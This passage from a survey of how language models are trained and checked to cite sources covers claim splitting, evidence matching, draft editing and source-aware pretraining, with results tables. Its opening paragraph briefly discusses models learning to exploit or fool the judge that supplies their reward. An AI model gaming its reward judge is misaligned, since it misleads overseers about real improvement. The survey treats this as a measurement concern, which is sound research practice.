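Grading with a different judge from the one used for the reward helps to distinguish real improvement from exploiting the judge. SelfCite's reward came from the model's own probabilities and its grades from GPT-4o, so its gains are unlikely to reflect a weakness shared by both. Human checks like START's are better still, but they need to be done after reinforcement learning. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the judge agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 decisions about whether cited pages supported a statement, but those decisions concerned an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning,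 so the figure can't show whether the agent later learned to fool the judge.

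## Adding citations to a finished answer

Post-hoc attribution looks for evidence for each part of a finished answer without changing the wording, unlike the training methods above, which all change what a model writes. AGREE and LongCite used it to label training data, but it also works on answers meant for readers, including those from a commercial model that the developer can't retrain. It can't fix a claim that no source supports, whereas a system that can edit the answer could change the claim to fit the evidence.

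A typical system has five steps:

1. *Split* the answer into claims.
2. *Rewrite* each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The rewritten claims are only for searching, and the reader still sees the original sentence.
3. *Search* the documents for text that might support each claim.
4. *Judge* whether the text does support it.
5. *Attach* a citation to the original sentence, or leave the sentence uncited.

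### How finely to split

A sentence that combines facts from different places may not closely resemble any one of its sources. In *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024) therefore had ChatGPT break each sentence into independent facts. ChatGPT sometimes split sentences that were already simple, and sometimes invented facts, which makes the system look for evidence of claims that aren't in the answer.

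Ramu, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition*, used GPT-4 to compare fine and coarse splitting of answers into claims. One of their examples is a search engine's answer about painting cast iron, which opens by asking whether the user wants information on the subject. Fine splitting turned this question into two "facts", one of them that the person is looking for information, and turned a sentence about cleaning the iron and removing rust or old paint into four claims. For coarse splitting, the prompt included the user's question, the whole answer, examples of good and bad claims, and instructions to divide sentences at conjunctions. Coarse splitting produced no claims from the opening question and two from the sentence about cleaning.

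The table shows how well the resulting citations matched the evidence that human annotators had marked. Each cell gives the F1 score for Verifiability, a set of search engines' answers, and then for QASPER, a set of questions about research papers:

| Matching method | Whole sentences | Fine splitting | Coarse splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59 / 26 | 27 / 13 | 60 / 23 |
| MonoT5 | 61 / 29 | 55 / 23 | 62 / 28 |
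| GPT-4 | 39 / 16 | 29 / 21 | 42 / 26 |

BM25 and MonoT5 are search methods that each returned one sentence, while GPT-4 could return several. The rows therefore aren't comparable. Fine splitting did worse than no splitting in five of the six comparisons. Coarse splitting helped GPT-4 and made little difference to the search methods.

Rewriting a claim can require information that neither the question nor the answer contains. Balasubramanian, Basu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*. The question is who wrote the famous 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway, and the answer is F. Scott Fitzgerald. One source sentence names the author of *The Great Gatsby* and another names its narrator, so a searchable claim needs the title, which appears only in the documents. Sancheti and colleagues had ChatGPT split answers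 without access to the documents, so it couldn't have added the title.

### Matching a claim that needs two sources

Another answer about cast iron, also from Ramu and colleagues, has one sentence that needs two pieces of evidence and one that has none. The answer and its claims are paraphrased here:

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | First coat the iron with an oil-based primer, to create a smooth surface and help the paint stick. | You can find cast-iron paint on Amazon. |
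| Claims after splitting | Coat the iron with oil-based primer first. The primer creates a smooth surface and helps the paint stick. | The same sentence |
| Annotators' evidence | A: "Coat the cast iron with oil-based primer." B: "Priming the metal creates a smooth surface and will help the paint adhere." | None |
| MonoT5, whole sentence | C, about wiping small pieces with a damp rag, and D, about applying oil-based paint | E, an invitation to read the full guide |
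| MonoT5, split | A and C | E |
| GPT-4, whole sentence | A, B and D | None |
| GPT-4, split | A and B | None |

Matching by *text similarity* takes the least computation. BM25 scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. Other systems compare embeddings of the two texts, which lets them match paraphrases. MonoT5 is a language model trained to rate how relevant a text is to a query. All of these methods rank sentences, so one always comes first, even if it is irrelevant. A minimum score would allow the system to cite nothing, but Ramu and colleagues found that a suitable minimum is hard to set and varies between datasets.

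*Entailment models* test for support directly. When a claim needs several sentences, however, the system has to test combinations of them, and a document with *N* sentences has 2ᴺ combinations. Sancheti and colleagues avoid this by adding one sentence at a time. Suppose that the system tests the first cast-iron sentence without splitting it, and that the entailment model gives these invented probabilities:

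| Round | Best evidence so far | Probability that it implies the sentence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.35 | Keep B |
| 2 | B and A | 0.90 | Keep A, because the gain is more than 0.3 |
| 3 | B, A and D | 0.91 | Stop, because the gain is too small |

This depends on a good first choice. If neither A nor B raises the probability much alone, the system could start with an irrelevant sentence and stop before it finds the pair. Splitting the claim reduces this risk because A and B each support one of the smaller claims.

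On Verifiability, MonoT5 was better at finding one piece of evidence, with an F1 of 59.3 compared with 45.9 for the entailment system. When up to four citations were allowed per sentence, the entailment system scored higher, with 49.9 compared with 38.9. The annotators had marked an average of 1.6 pieces of evidence per sentence, so a method that always returns four can't have a precision above 40%, but the entailment system could stop earlier. Without the step-by-step selection, its F1 fell to 27.6.

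A language model can also do the matching. GPT-4 received the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, with instructions to copy out up to two that supported the claim, or none. It correctly left the Amazon sentence uncited, but deciding what to leave uncited was generally difficult. Even with coarse splitting, the method attached citations to 473 of 573 sentences that didn't need any.

### Looking inside the model

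If the documents were in the prompt, the model's internal computations may show where an answer came from. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) observed that answers based on a document often consist of copied passages joined by "glue text". It proposed that the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, indicate where a passage was copied from. The paper's method uses these states to find the copied parts of an answer and link them to the source. It did as well as GPT-4 or better, without further training or a separate search system.

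Other methods use *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identifies a small set of attention heads, the units that carry out attention, whose activity points to the source of an answer. The model computes this activity anyway, so attribution takes almost no extra computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise treats the parts of the prompt with the highest attribution scores as citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* first finds the answer tokens that are sensitive to the documents, then identifies which document contributed to each one.

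Like constrained decoding, these methods don't work with many commercial services. They also measure influence, and a sentence can influence an answer without supporting it.

### Searching before or after answering

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, compared systems that search before answering with systems that answer first and then find a source. Each system had to answer short factual questions from Natural Questions and cite one paragraph of Wikipedia for each answer. The evaluation used 1,000 questions, and five people judged each result by the AIS standard.

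In the *retrieve-then-read* systems, a search model found 50 passages and a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the full question set, answered from them. In the *post-hoc* systems, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, answered from memory after seeing 64 worked examples. The software then searched for the question and answer together. The table shows the main variants, in per cent:

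| System | Answer matches the reference | Cited passage supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, answer from the top passage and cite it | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| Search first, read 50 passages, cite one containing the answer | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Search first, entailment model picks the citation | 53.3 | 71.4 |
| Answer from memory, cite the top search result | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Answer from memory, cite a result containing the answer | 49.5 | 55.6 |
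| Answer from memory, entailment model picks the citation | 49.5 | 59.0 |

The systems in the second and fifth rows both cite the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer's exact words. The system that had read the passages before answering gave better answers and better citations. But it also had far more training on this kind of question, so the order of steps can't explain the whole difference. The post-hoc approach is easier to set up for new subjects that don't have thousands of training questions.

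The entailment model improved the choice of passage in both approaches, though by less than its own scores suggest. Its scores had a 0.96 correlation with human ratings across whole systems, but the agreement was much weaker on individual questions, so the passage it scored highest was not always the one people found convincing.

### When the nearest passage isn't evidence

ALCE, whose answers are longer, shows how badly this can go. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached to each statement the most similar of the 100 passages already retrieved for the question. Each cell gives answer coverage, citation recall and citation precision, in per cent:

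| Dataset | Written from five passages | Written from memory, then cited |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 / 73.6 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 26.7 / 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 / 20.5 / 20.9 | 32.9 / 10.0 / 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 / 51.1 / 50.0 | 18.6 / 15.5 / 15.5 |

On ASQA, the answers from memory contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written with retrieved passages in the prompt, and on the other two datasets they contained more. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages in the prompt easily distracted the model. But the citations added afterward to the answers from memory supported only about a quarter of the statements on ASQA, and a smaller share on the other datasets.

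Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that many statements were correct but unlike any retrieved passage. A model can draw on anything in its training data, while the pool held only 100 passages, which a search had chosen from the question alone. The supporting text might be elsewhere in Wikipedia or nowhere in it. The method had no step for judging support, so it attached the nearest passage anyway. It also gave each statement exactly one citation, so it couldn't support a claim that needs two passages. Recall and precision are identical because each statement and its only citation pass or fail together.

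Adding a perfect judge would have removed every bad citation and raised precision to 100%, but recall would have stayed at 26.7% because ALCE also counts an uncited statement as a failure. To raise recall, the system would have to search again for each claim or start from an answer based on the documents. LongCite's pipeline also adds citations after the answer is written, but GLM-4 writes that answer from the document being cited, so the document usually contains the evidence.

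### Training a model to split and match

Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study answers of this second kind, which combine several parts of the source documents, and treat attribution as a reasoning task. A system asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality might answer "Yes, both were American". Their model first reasons that one document calls Derrickson an American director and another calls Wood an American filmmaker. It then writes one claim about each man and copies a supporting sentence after each claim.

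Prompting alone can produce some of the benefit. In the paper's 2025 preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step and either listed the supporting sentences directly or split the answer first. Splitting raised its F1 from 60.8 to 75.1 on HotpotQA and from 69.6 to 80.2 on MuSiQue, a similar set of questions. F1 also rose from 27.2 to 40.2 on Verifiability, but fell slightly on QASPER, from 49.1 to 47.8.

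Smaller models followed these instructions poorly, so the researchers trained two, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using a method they call DecompTune. They collected about 90,000 examples from existing datasets, including LongCite's. The documents in MuSiQue and HotpotQA are very short, so the researchers used a language model to pad them to at least 500 words without repeating the facts that served as evidence. They then used another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to split each answer into claims and match them with the reference evidence. Qwen2.5-14B was given no other source text, so the labels are more reliable, but the trained model probably gets little practice in recognising unsupported claims.

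Training began with imitation of these examples and continued with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. One reward was for the right format and another for quoting sentences that appear word for word in the documents. Without the second, the share of exact quotations soon fell. The third reward was for finding the reference evidence:

reward = *M* / (0.25 · *P* + 0.75 · *G*)

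Here *P* is the number of sentences the model cites, *G* is the number in the reference, and *M* is the number that match, with partial credit for near matches. If the reference has two sentences, citing only one of them scores 1/1.75 = 0.57, while citing both plus an irrelevant one scores 2/2.25 = 0.89. An ordinary F1 score would give 0.67 and 0.80, so this version penalises missing evidence more heavily. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average recall from 55.4% to 62.1%, but lowered precision from 70.7% to 66.9%.

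These are the F1 scores against the reference evidence. All the prompted models split the answer first:

| System | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.4 | 39.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| Attention head | 41.0 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 54.2 | 52.9 | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation only | 41.4 | 56.6 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation and GRPO | 79.2 | 82.5 | 46.2 | 49.2 |
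| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 80.2 | 75.1 | 47.8 | 40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 51.4 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Imitation barely improved the scores, but it taught the model to do the whole task in one call, whereas the prompted Qwen model needed a separate call for every claim. The methods based on the model's internals usually found a correct sentence but missed the others. On MuSiQue, the attention method had 75.3% precision and 28.2% recall.

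The comparison with the commercial models, which were already more than a year old in October 2026, makes the trained model look better than it is. It had learned which sentences annotators tend to choose from the training portions of the same four datasets, and other good evidence did not count toward the score. When GPT-4.1 instead judged whether the citations supported the answers, on these datasets and two sets of summaries, 71.2% of the trained model's citations were relevant, compared with 74.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The trained model and GPT-4.1-mini both scored 72.1 out of 100 for how fully their citations supported the answer, and Claude scored 69.2. The trained model did worst on the summaries of scientific papers, which were not among its training tasks. Only 56.3% of its citations there were relevant, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

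## Checking and revising citations before the answer is shown

A system that checks an answer before the reader sees it can choose a different answer, rewrite a claim or cite a better source. These revisions all depend on the checker distinguishing good citations from bad ones, and in many systems the checker is the same model that wrote the citations.

### Keeping the best of several drafts

Gao and colleagues tried the simplest approach on ALCE. They had ChatGPT answer each question four times from the same five passages and kept the answer with the highest citation recall, as measured by the entailment model. GopherCite also uses this best-of-n method, but it selects answers with a reward model trained on human preferences.

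| Dataset | Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | One answer | 73.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 |
| ASQA | Best of four | 84.8 | 81.6 | 40.2 |
| ELI5 | One answer | 51.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 |
| ELI5 | Best of four | 69.3 | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| QAMPARI | One answer | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| QAMPARI | Best of four | 21.2 | 21.4 | 22.8 |

Selecting among four drafts greatly improved citations on ASQA and ELI5, with little change in how much of the expected content the answers contained. It hardly improved citations on QAMPARI, perhaps because all four lists usually had the same weaknesses, so there was often no good draft to select.

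As with AGREE and START, the same entailment model chose the answers and graded them, which inflates the scores. Gao and colleagues therefore had people judge the citations too:

| Dataset | Recall by human rating | Recall by entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 74.7 → 79.3 | 75.3 → 83.9 |
| ELI5 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 52.8 → 63.0 |

The human raters found a smaller improvement, about half of the automatically measured gain on ASQA and nearly nine-tenths of it on ELI5. They also found higher citation precision on both datasets.

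### Editing the draft to fit the evidence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that can edit text from any language model. It uses Google's PaLM, prompted with a few demonstrations, and works in five steps:

1. *Ask.* PaLM reads the draft and writes search questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and software pools the questions.
2. *Search.* Software fetches five web pages for each question, cuts them into overlapping snippets of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant snippet.
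3. *Compare.* PaLM states how the draft would answer the question and how the snippet would answer it, then decides whether the two agree.
4. *Edit.* If they disagree, PaLM identifies the faulty words and rewrites the draft with as little change as possible. Software rejects very large edits.
5. *Report.* Software chooses up to five snippets that best cover the questions, and presents them with the text.

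The third and fourth steps repeat for every question, starting each time from the text as edited so far.

One demonstration in the prompt uses a short text about the nose, which claims that the nostrils switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. The question is how often they switch, and the snippet gives an average of about two hours. The edit changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. But the snippet isn't about sleep, so it doesn't fully support the corrected sentence.

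In a cleaner edit from the test set, the draft described a commission on government pay in India and said, "It was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." RARR found an article that dated the report to 19 November 2015 and changed 2016 to 2015.

The researchers measured two things. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that the snippets fully support, as judged by people using the AIS standard. *Preservation* is how much of the draft survives:

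preservation = *I* × max(1 − (edit distance / length of the draft), 0)

Here *I* is 1 if human raters find that the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. The edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced. The passage about the pay commission has 131 characters and RARR changed one of them, so if the intent is intact, preservation is 1 − 1/131 = 0.99. Measuring preservation is necessary because an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a retrieved document.

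The researchers compared RARR with EFEC, an editor trained to correct single claims, and with the part of LaMDA that searches and revises. They used answers to Natural Questions, chains of reasoning for yes/no questions, and replies in a conversation. Each cell gives attribution before and after editing, then preservation, in per cent:

| Text | EFEC | LaMDA | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 → 48.3; 10.4 | 18.3 → 30.4; 21.1 | 35.4 → 43.4; 83.1 |
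| Reasoning | 24.5 → 51.7; 3.8 | 15.8 → 27.0; 33.7 | 24.5 → 31.5; 84.6 |
| Conversation | 13.2 → 48.7; 23.7 | 16.0 → 27.1; 12.0 | 13.2 → 28.3; 78.1 |

EFEC produced the best-supported text, but often by deleting most of the draft. It cut the passage on the pay commission to one sentence giving the year the commission was created, and left out the commission's chairman and report. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both rival methods, since neither was designed to preserve a draft of several sentences.

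The "before" figures already include the benefit of searching for evidence, so RARR's editing added between 7 and 15 percentage points. After editing, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was still 88%, which shows that much better results were possible without rewriting everything. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, even invented ones. It also struggles with statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as "video games require electricity."

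Without the step that checks whether the evidence disagrees with the draft, PaLM edited the text after every search, and the automatic attribution score on the factual answers fell from 54.9% to 50.6%. In one case, a draft claimed that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A snippet described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general, and PaLM changed the cause to ballast water.

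The full system also made bad edits. It correctly reduced Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. It also replaced NBC, the correct network for the series *In the Heat of the Night*, with MeTV because a page advertised the programme there, which gave the false claim a supporting source.

PaLM dates from 2022, and a current model would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Researchers still use RARR's approach as a point of comparison, for example in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

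### Critics that work while the answer is being written

RARR starts its work after the draft is complete. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to judge each sentence as it writes. The model's vocabulary includes special tokens for four judgements:

| Judgement | What the model considers | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Should it search? | The question and the answer so far | Yes, no, or continue with the same evidence |
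| Is the passage relevant? | The question and one passage | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | The question, the passage and the sentence | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Is the answer useful? | The question and the answer | 1 to 5 |

To answer a question, the model writes one possible next sentence for each retrieved passage and gives its verdicts on each. Software then scores the sentences:

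score = *p* + 1.0 · *relevance* + 1.0 · *support* + 0.5 · *usefulness*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the sentence. Each of the other terms is the probability of the best verdict, such as "fully", as a share of the total for all verdicts of that type. Suppose the question is who took over as chief engineer of the Brooklyn Bridge. With invented probabilities, two candidates might score as follows:

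| Sentence | Passage | *p* | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Roebling took over. | P2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.55 |
| Emily Roebling took over. | P3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.90 |

The model assigns the second sentence a higher probability, but the software ranks the first higher because its passage supports it. After each sentence, the software keeps the two best partial answers and continues from both. The critic affects which sentences are kept but does not rewrite them.

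On ASQA, Self-RAG with 13 billion parameters had a citation precision of 70.3% and a recall of 71.3%. ChatGPT with the same passages had lower precision (65.1%) but higher recall (76.6%), and its answers contained more of the expected facts (40.7% against 31.7%). Self-RAG's results were strong for a small model in 2023, although its training data included examples from ASQA. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same questions and answers, but without passages or verdicts, had a citation recall of 7.5%, compared with 67.8% for Self-RAG of the same size. That gap can't be attributed to the verdicts alone, because the weaker model also wasn't trained to use passages.

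Developers can change the weights in the score without retraining. When Asai and colleagues gave more weight to support, citation precision rose and fluency fell. They explain that longer, more fluent text tends to contain more claims that its citations don't fully support.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) makes larger changes by revising answers in rounds. The system answers scientific questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. The model reads the question and the retrieved passages, writes a draft, and writes up to three sentences of feedback, for example that the draft covers only results on question answering and should add other tasks. If something is missing, the model also writes a search query, and software adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then revises the answer for each piece of feedback in turn. Finally, it checks that every statement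 that needs a citation has one that supports it, and adds any that are missing.

With GPT-4o writing the answers, the full procedure had a higher citation F1 than plain retrieval on all four sets of questions that required several papers. Citation F1 rose from 31.1 to 39.5 in computer science, where answers also became more correct (52.4 to 57.7), and from 21.9 to 43.5 in neuroscience. The cost per question rose from about 1 cent to 5 cents. With Llama 3.1 70B, citation F1 in computer science rose from 24.5 to 45.9, but on another set an automatic score for relevance, coverage and organisation fell from 4.24 to 4.03 out of 5. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the feedback, since the full procedure also includes further searches and the final citation check.

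More rounds of revision can make an answer worse. When the researchers used OpenScholar to produce training data, they had the model compare each first draft with the final version. It picked the first draft about 20% of the time, because the final version had become repetitive or over-edited.

### Moving misplaced citations

Sometimes a retrieved document supports a sentence, but the citation points to a different one. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) examined a question-answering product they had developed at Amazon. For one of its models, which they call Model C, about 80% of the facts that the cited documents didn't support were present in another retrieved document.

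CiteFix compares each cited fact with all the retrieved documents and replaces its citations with the best matches. It leaves the wording alone and keeps the same number of citations. In the earlier bridge answer with the wrong label, the last sentence cites P4, which is about the Manhattan Bridge. That sentence shares nine different words and numbers with P1, including both years, but only four with P4, so matching by shared words would change the citation back to P1.

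CiteFix can't fix every fault in that example. It treats all the text between one citation and the next as a single fact. If the middle sentence has no citation, CiteFix groups it with the last sentence, and the two share a single citation. If all three citations come at the end, they stay there. CiteFix also can't remove a citation from an invented fact, because it always returns the nearest documents.

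Maheshwari and colleagues compared several ways of finding the best match for Model C. Two people checked the answers to 50 questions for each version. The gains are relative to Model C without correction, and the last column is the time within which the checker handled 90% of facts:

| Checker | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 |
| Shared words, plus relevance to the question | +13.6% | 0.015 |
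| Embeddings from an existing model | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| Embeddings from a model trained for this task | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| Model C, asked for the best document | +7.0% | 1.586 |

Counting shared words did almost as well as the trained model and was about 25 times as fast. Word counting probably works because the answers stay close to the wording of the documents. Answers that paraphrased more freely would be harder to match this way.

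### What a repair takes away

A repair that removes weak claims will raise the share of supported claims even if nothing else improves. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) measured what reports lose in such repairs. A research agent based on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, wrote short cited reports on 63 research questions. Each question came from a real paper, and the gold citations were the papers in that paper's reference list. Chaganti tried three repairs on the finished reports: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting weak claims, and attaching new citations to weak claims.

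Chaganti's "faithfulness" is the share of cited claims that their cited sources support, so it doesn't show whether the model used those sources. His "citation recall" is gold-citation coverage. The combined measure, "trustworthy coverage", is the product of the two:

| Version | Cited claims supported | Gold-citation coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
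| Weak claims rewritten | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Weak claims re-cited | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |

All three repairs raised support by about half or more, but they lost between 22% and 31% of the gold citations, so the reports covered less of the literature. The loss is easiest to explain when the agent drops a claim, because this also removes the citation, and the report may not mention that paper anywhere else.

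Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the draft on the product of the two measures, which he describes as close to 0.19 for every version. His figures don't quite fit this, since the product is higher after every repair, by 10% to 17% in relative terms. He reports no significance test for this comparison, so the rise may be noise, but the data don't show that repair gained nothing. The product is also only one way to weigh the two measures. A reader who wants to trust every citation might accept the loss, while one who needs a complete survey of the field might not.

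Chaganti avoided this loss in a separate experiment with longer reports by letting the agent read 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. The share of supported claims rose from 0.446 to 0.581, while gold-citation coverage fell only slightly, from 0.403 to 0.396. Some claims that a checker would have to repair later may therefore be unsupported because the agent saw too little of its sources.

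### Whether a model can judge its own citations

A model that misreads a passage while writing may misread it in the same way while checking. CiteFix tests this most directly, because it keeps the documents and answers the same and changes only the checker. Model C corrected some of its own citations when asked again, but its gain was about half that of the separate trained checker. The prompt limited Model C to giving a document number without reasoning, so a more careful self-check might have done better.

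Chaganti cites earlier studies in which small models corrected themselves only with help from a strong external checker. Those studies were mostly about reasoning errors, so they are weaker evidence about citations. In his own experiment, the checker used for repairs and the judge that graded the reports came from different model families, so the rise in support is less open to the objection that applied to ALCE's automatic scores.

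A model can also check its own text more effectively when it has new evidence. PaLM wrote some of the drafts that RARR edited, and it also judged whether they disagreed with a web page that RARR had retrieved. The result depends on how the system searches for that page. One draft stated that California produces more peaches than any other state. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, but RARR's neutral question, which state produces the most peaches, found a newer article that named South Carolina. Gao, Dai and colleagues warn that searching with the draft's own sentences encourages confirmation bias.

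Outside help can also come during training. Self-RAG makes its own judgements when it answers, but it learned to make them from a separate critic model, which was trained on GPT-4's judgements. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types of judgement. In a small check of 50 samples, people mostly agreed with Self-RAG's judgements of relevance and support. SelfCite used no outside judge and computed its reward from the model's own probabilities. Both results suggest that a model can judge its own citations usefully, but neither method simply asks the model whether they are right.

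A separate checker can also do harm if the model writing the answer already cites well. In CiteFix's tests, the newer Model B correctly cited 14.9% more facts than Model C before any correction. Matching by shared words and relevance reduced that lead to 10.7%, while the trained checker left it almost unchanged at 15.0%. Matching helped Model A more than the trained checker did, raising its lead from 5.4% to 16.0%, compared with 9.8% for the checker. The tests used only 50 questions, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a checker tuned on one model's mistakes will improve another's citations.

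## Training models to cite documents they saw in pretraining

Checking a citation requires the source text, which a model answering from memory doesn't have. During *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge text collection, developers rarely label documents in a way that would teach the model where a fact came from. Researchers have tried adding such labels and have also trained models to repeat the exact words of a trusted source.

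### Putting identifiers in the training text

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) further trained TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two stages. They first trained it on documents that each contained a unique identifier. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the right identifier after each answer. The main test used questions about the other half, which the model had seen but had not been trained to cite.

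The researchers generated 100,000 documents about fictional people so that each fact would belong to only one document. One document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and that Isaiah Brown studied graphic design, and it gives facts about two other people, surnamed Austin and Goodwin. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, joins the first three letters of each surname.

The position of the identifier mattered a great deal:

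| Position | Citations to the test documents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | Poor | Less accurate answers |
| After the text | Poor | The model links the identifier to the whole document, not to single facts |
| After every sentence | Correct for 47.3% of the questions answered correctly | About 80% more training text |
| After the text, and the model recites the rest of the document before citing | Reasonable | Longer answers |

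When the identifier comes at the end of a document, the model learns to produce it after the whole text, but at test time it must produce it after a question and answer that contain only one fact. Repeating the identifier throughout the document during training reduces this mismatch, as does having the model recite the document before giving the identifier at test time.

The 47.3% figure covers only questions the model answered correctly. The model answered 88.8% of all questions correctly, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42%. Software limited the model to identifiers that exist, so it could cite the wrong document but not an invented one.

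The model needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. The model also wasn't just matching surnames, because when two questions were about people with the same surname, its ten most likely identifiers for each question had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.08.

Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect on general ability using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose even without identifiers, because the generated biographies don't resemble normal writing. It rose most when the identifier followed every sentence. Reciting the document gave the best balance between citation and general ability.

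Labeling pretraining documents with their sources doesn't teach a model to cite them unless the model learns to produce the labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text but doesn't train the model to predict the address. The model can learn how text from a certain site reads, but it gets no practice naming the site.

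### Restating facts in both directions

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a more realistic collection of about 390 million tokens. It includes Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers, and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents written after the models' training. Each document's identifier is its title, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing or duplicated.

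Their baseline, *passive indexing*, puts the title at the end of each 768-token chunk of a document. *Active indexing* adds synthetic questions and answers that link facts and titles in both directions. Using the earlier passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, invented examples might be:

| Direction | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source to fact | According to "Roebling family", who took over as chief engineer? | Washington Roebling took over after his father died. |
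| Fact to source | Who was in charge of building the Brooklyn Bridge, and when did work begin? | Washington Roebling was chief engineer ("Roebling family"). Work began in January 1870 ("Brooklyn Bridge"). |

For the first kind, a language model picks up to ten important people, places or other items in a document and writes questions about each. For the second, software groups related chunks from two to four documents, and a language model writes a question that can only be answered using more than one of them. The two kinds add 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original collection.

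These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. Each cell gives citation precision and then answer correctness, in per cent. SciQAG has questions about arXiv papers:

| Training before citation practice | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 / 19.1 | 5.9 / 11.5 | 0.6 / 65.9 | 0.9 / 24.2 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 / 21.5 | 8.9 / 14.5 | 2.4 / 65.7 | 2.4 / 24.8 |
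| Active, source to fact | 26.7 / 25.8 | 18.6 / 14.6 | 23.6 / 65.6 | 12.6 / 30.3 |
| Active, fact to source | 31.4 / 25.4 | 28.0 / 17.1 | 30.8 / 66.5 | 21.6 / 29.1 |
| Active, both | 30.9 / 27.6 | 29.3 / 17.6 | 32.6 / 66.6 | 24.4 / 31.9 |

The reported gain of up to 30.2% is a rise of 30.2 percentage points, from 2.4% to 32.6% on SciQAG, which is more than a thirteenfold increase. The smallest gain over passive indexing was 6.8 points, on ASQA. Even with active indexing, more than two-thirds of the citations on each dataset failed the test. The test is slightly too strict on SciQAG and RepliQA because it accepts only the reference document. In 7% of the RepliQA examples, the model cited a different document that also supported its answer.

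Larger models did better, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 40.9% on ASQA. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a citation precision of 23.0% on ASQA and zero on ELI5 and SciQAG. The zero on ELI5 is not very informative because a language model had renamed some of the web pages for the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 couldn't have known the new titles.

To see why passive indexing fails, the researchers gave models trained on RepliQA different kinds of text and measured how often they ranked the right title first:

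| Text before the title | Passive indexing | Passive, with more repetition | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
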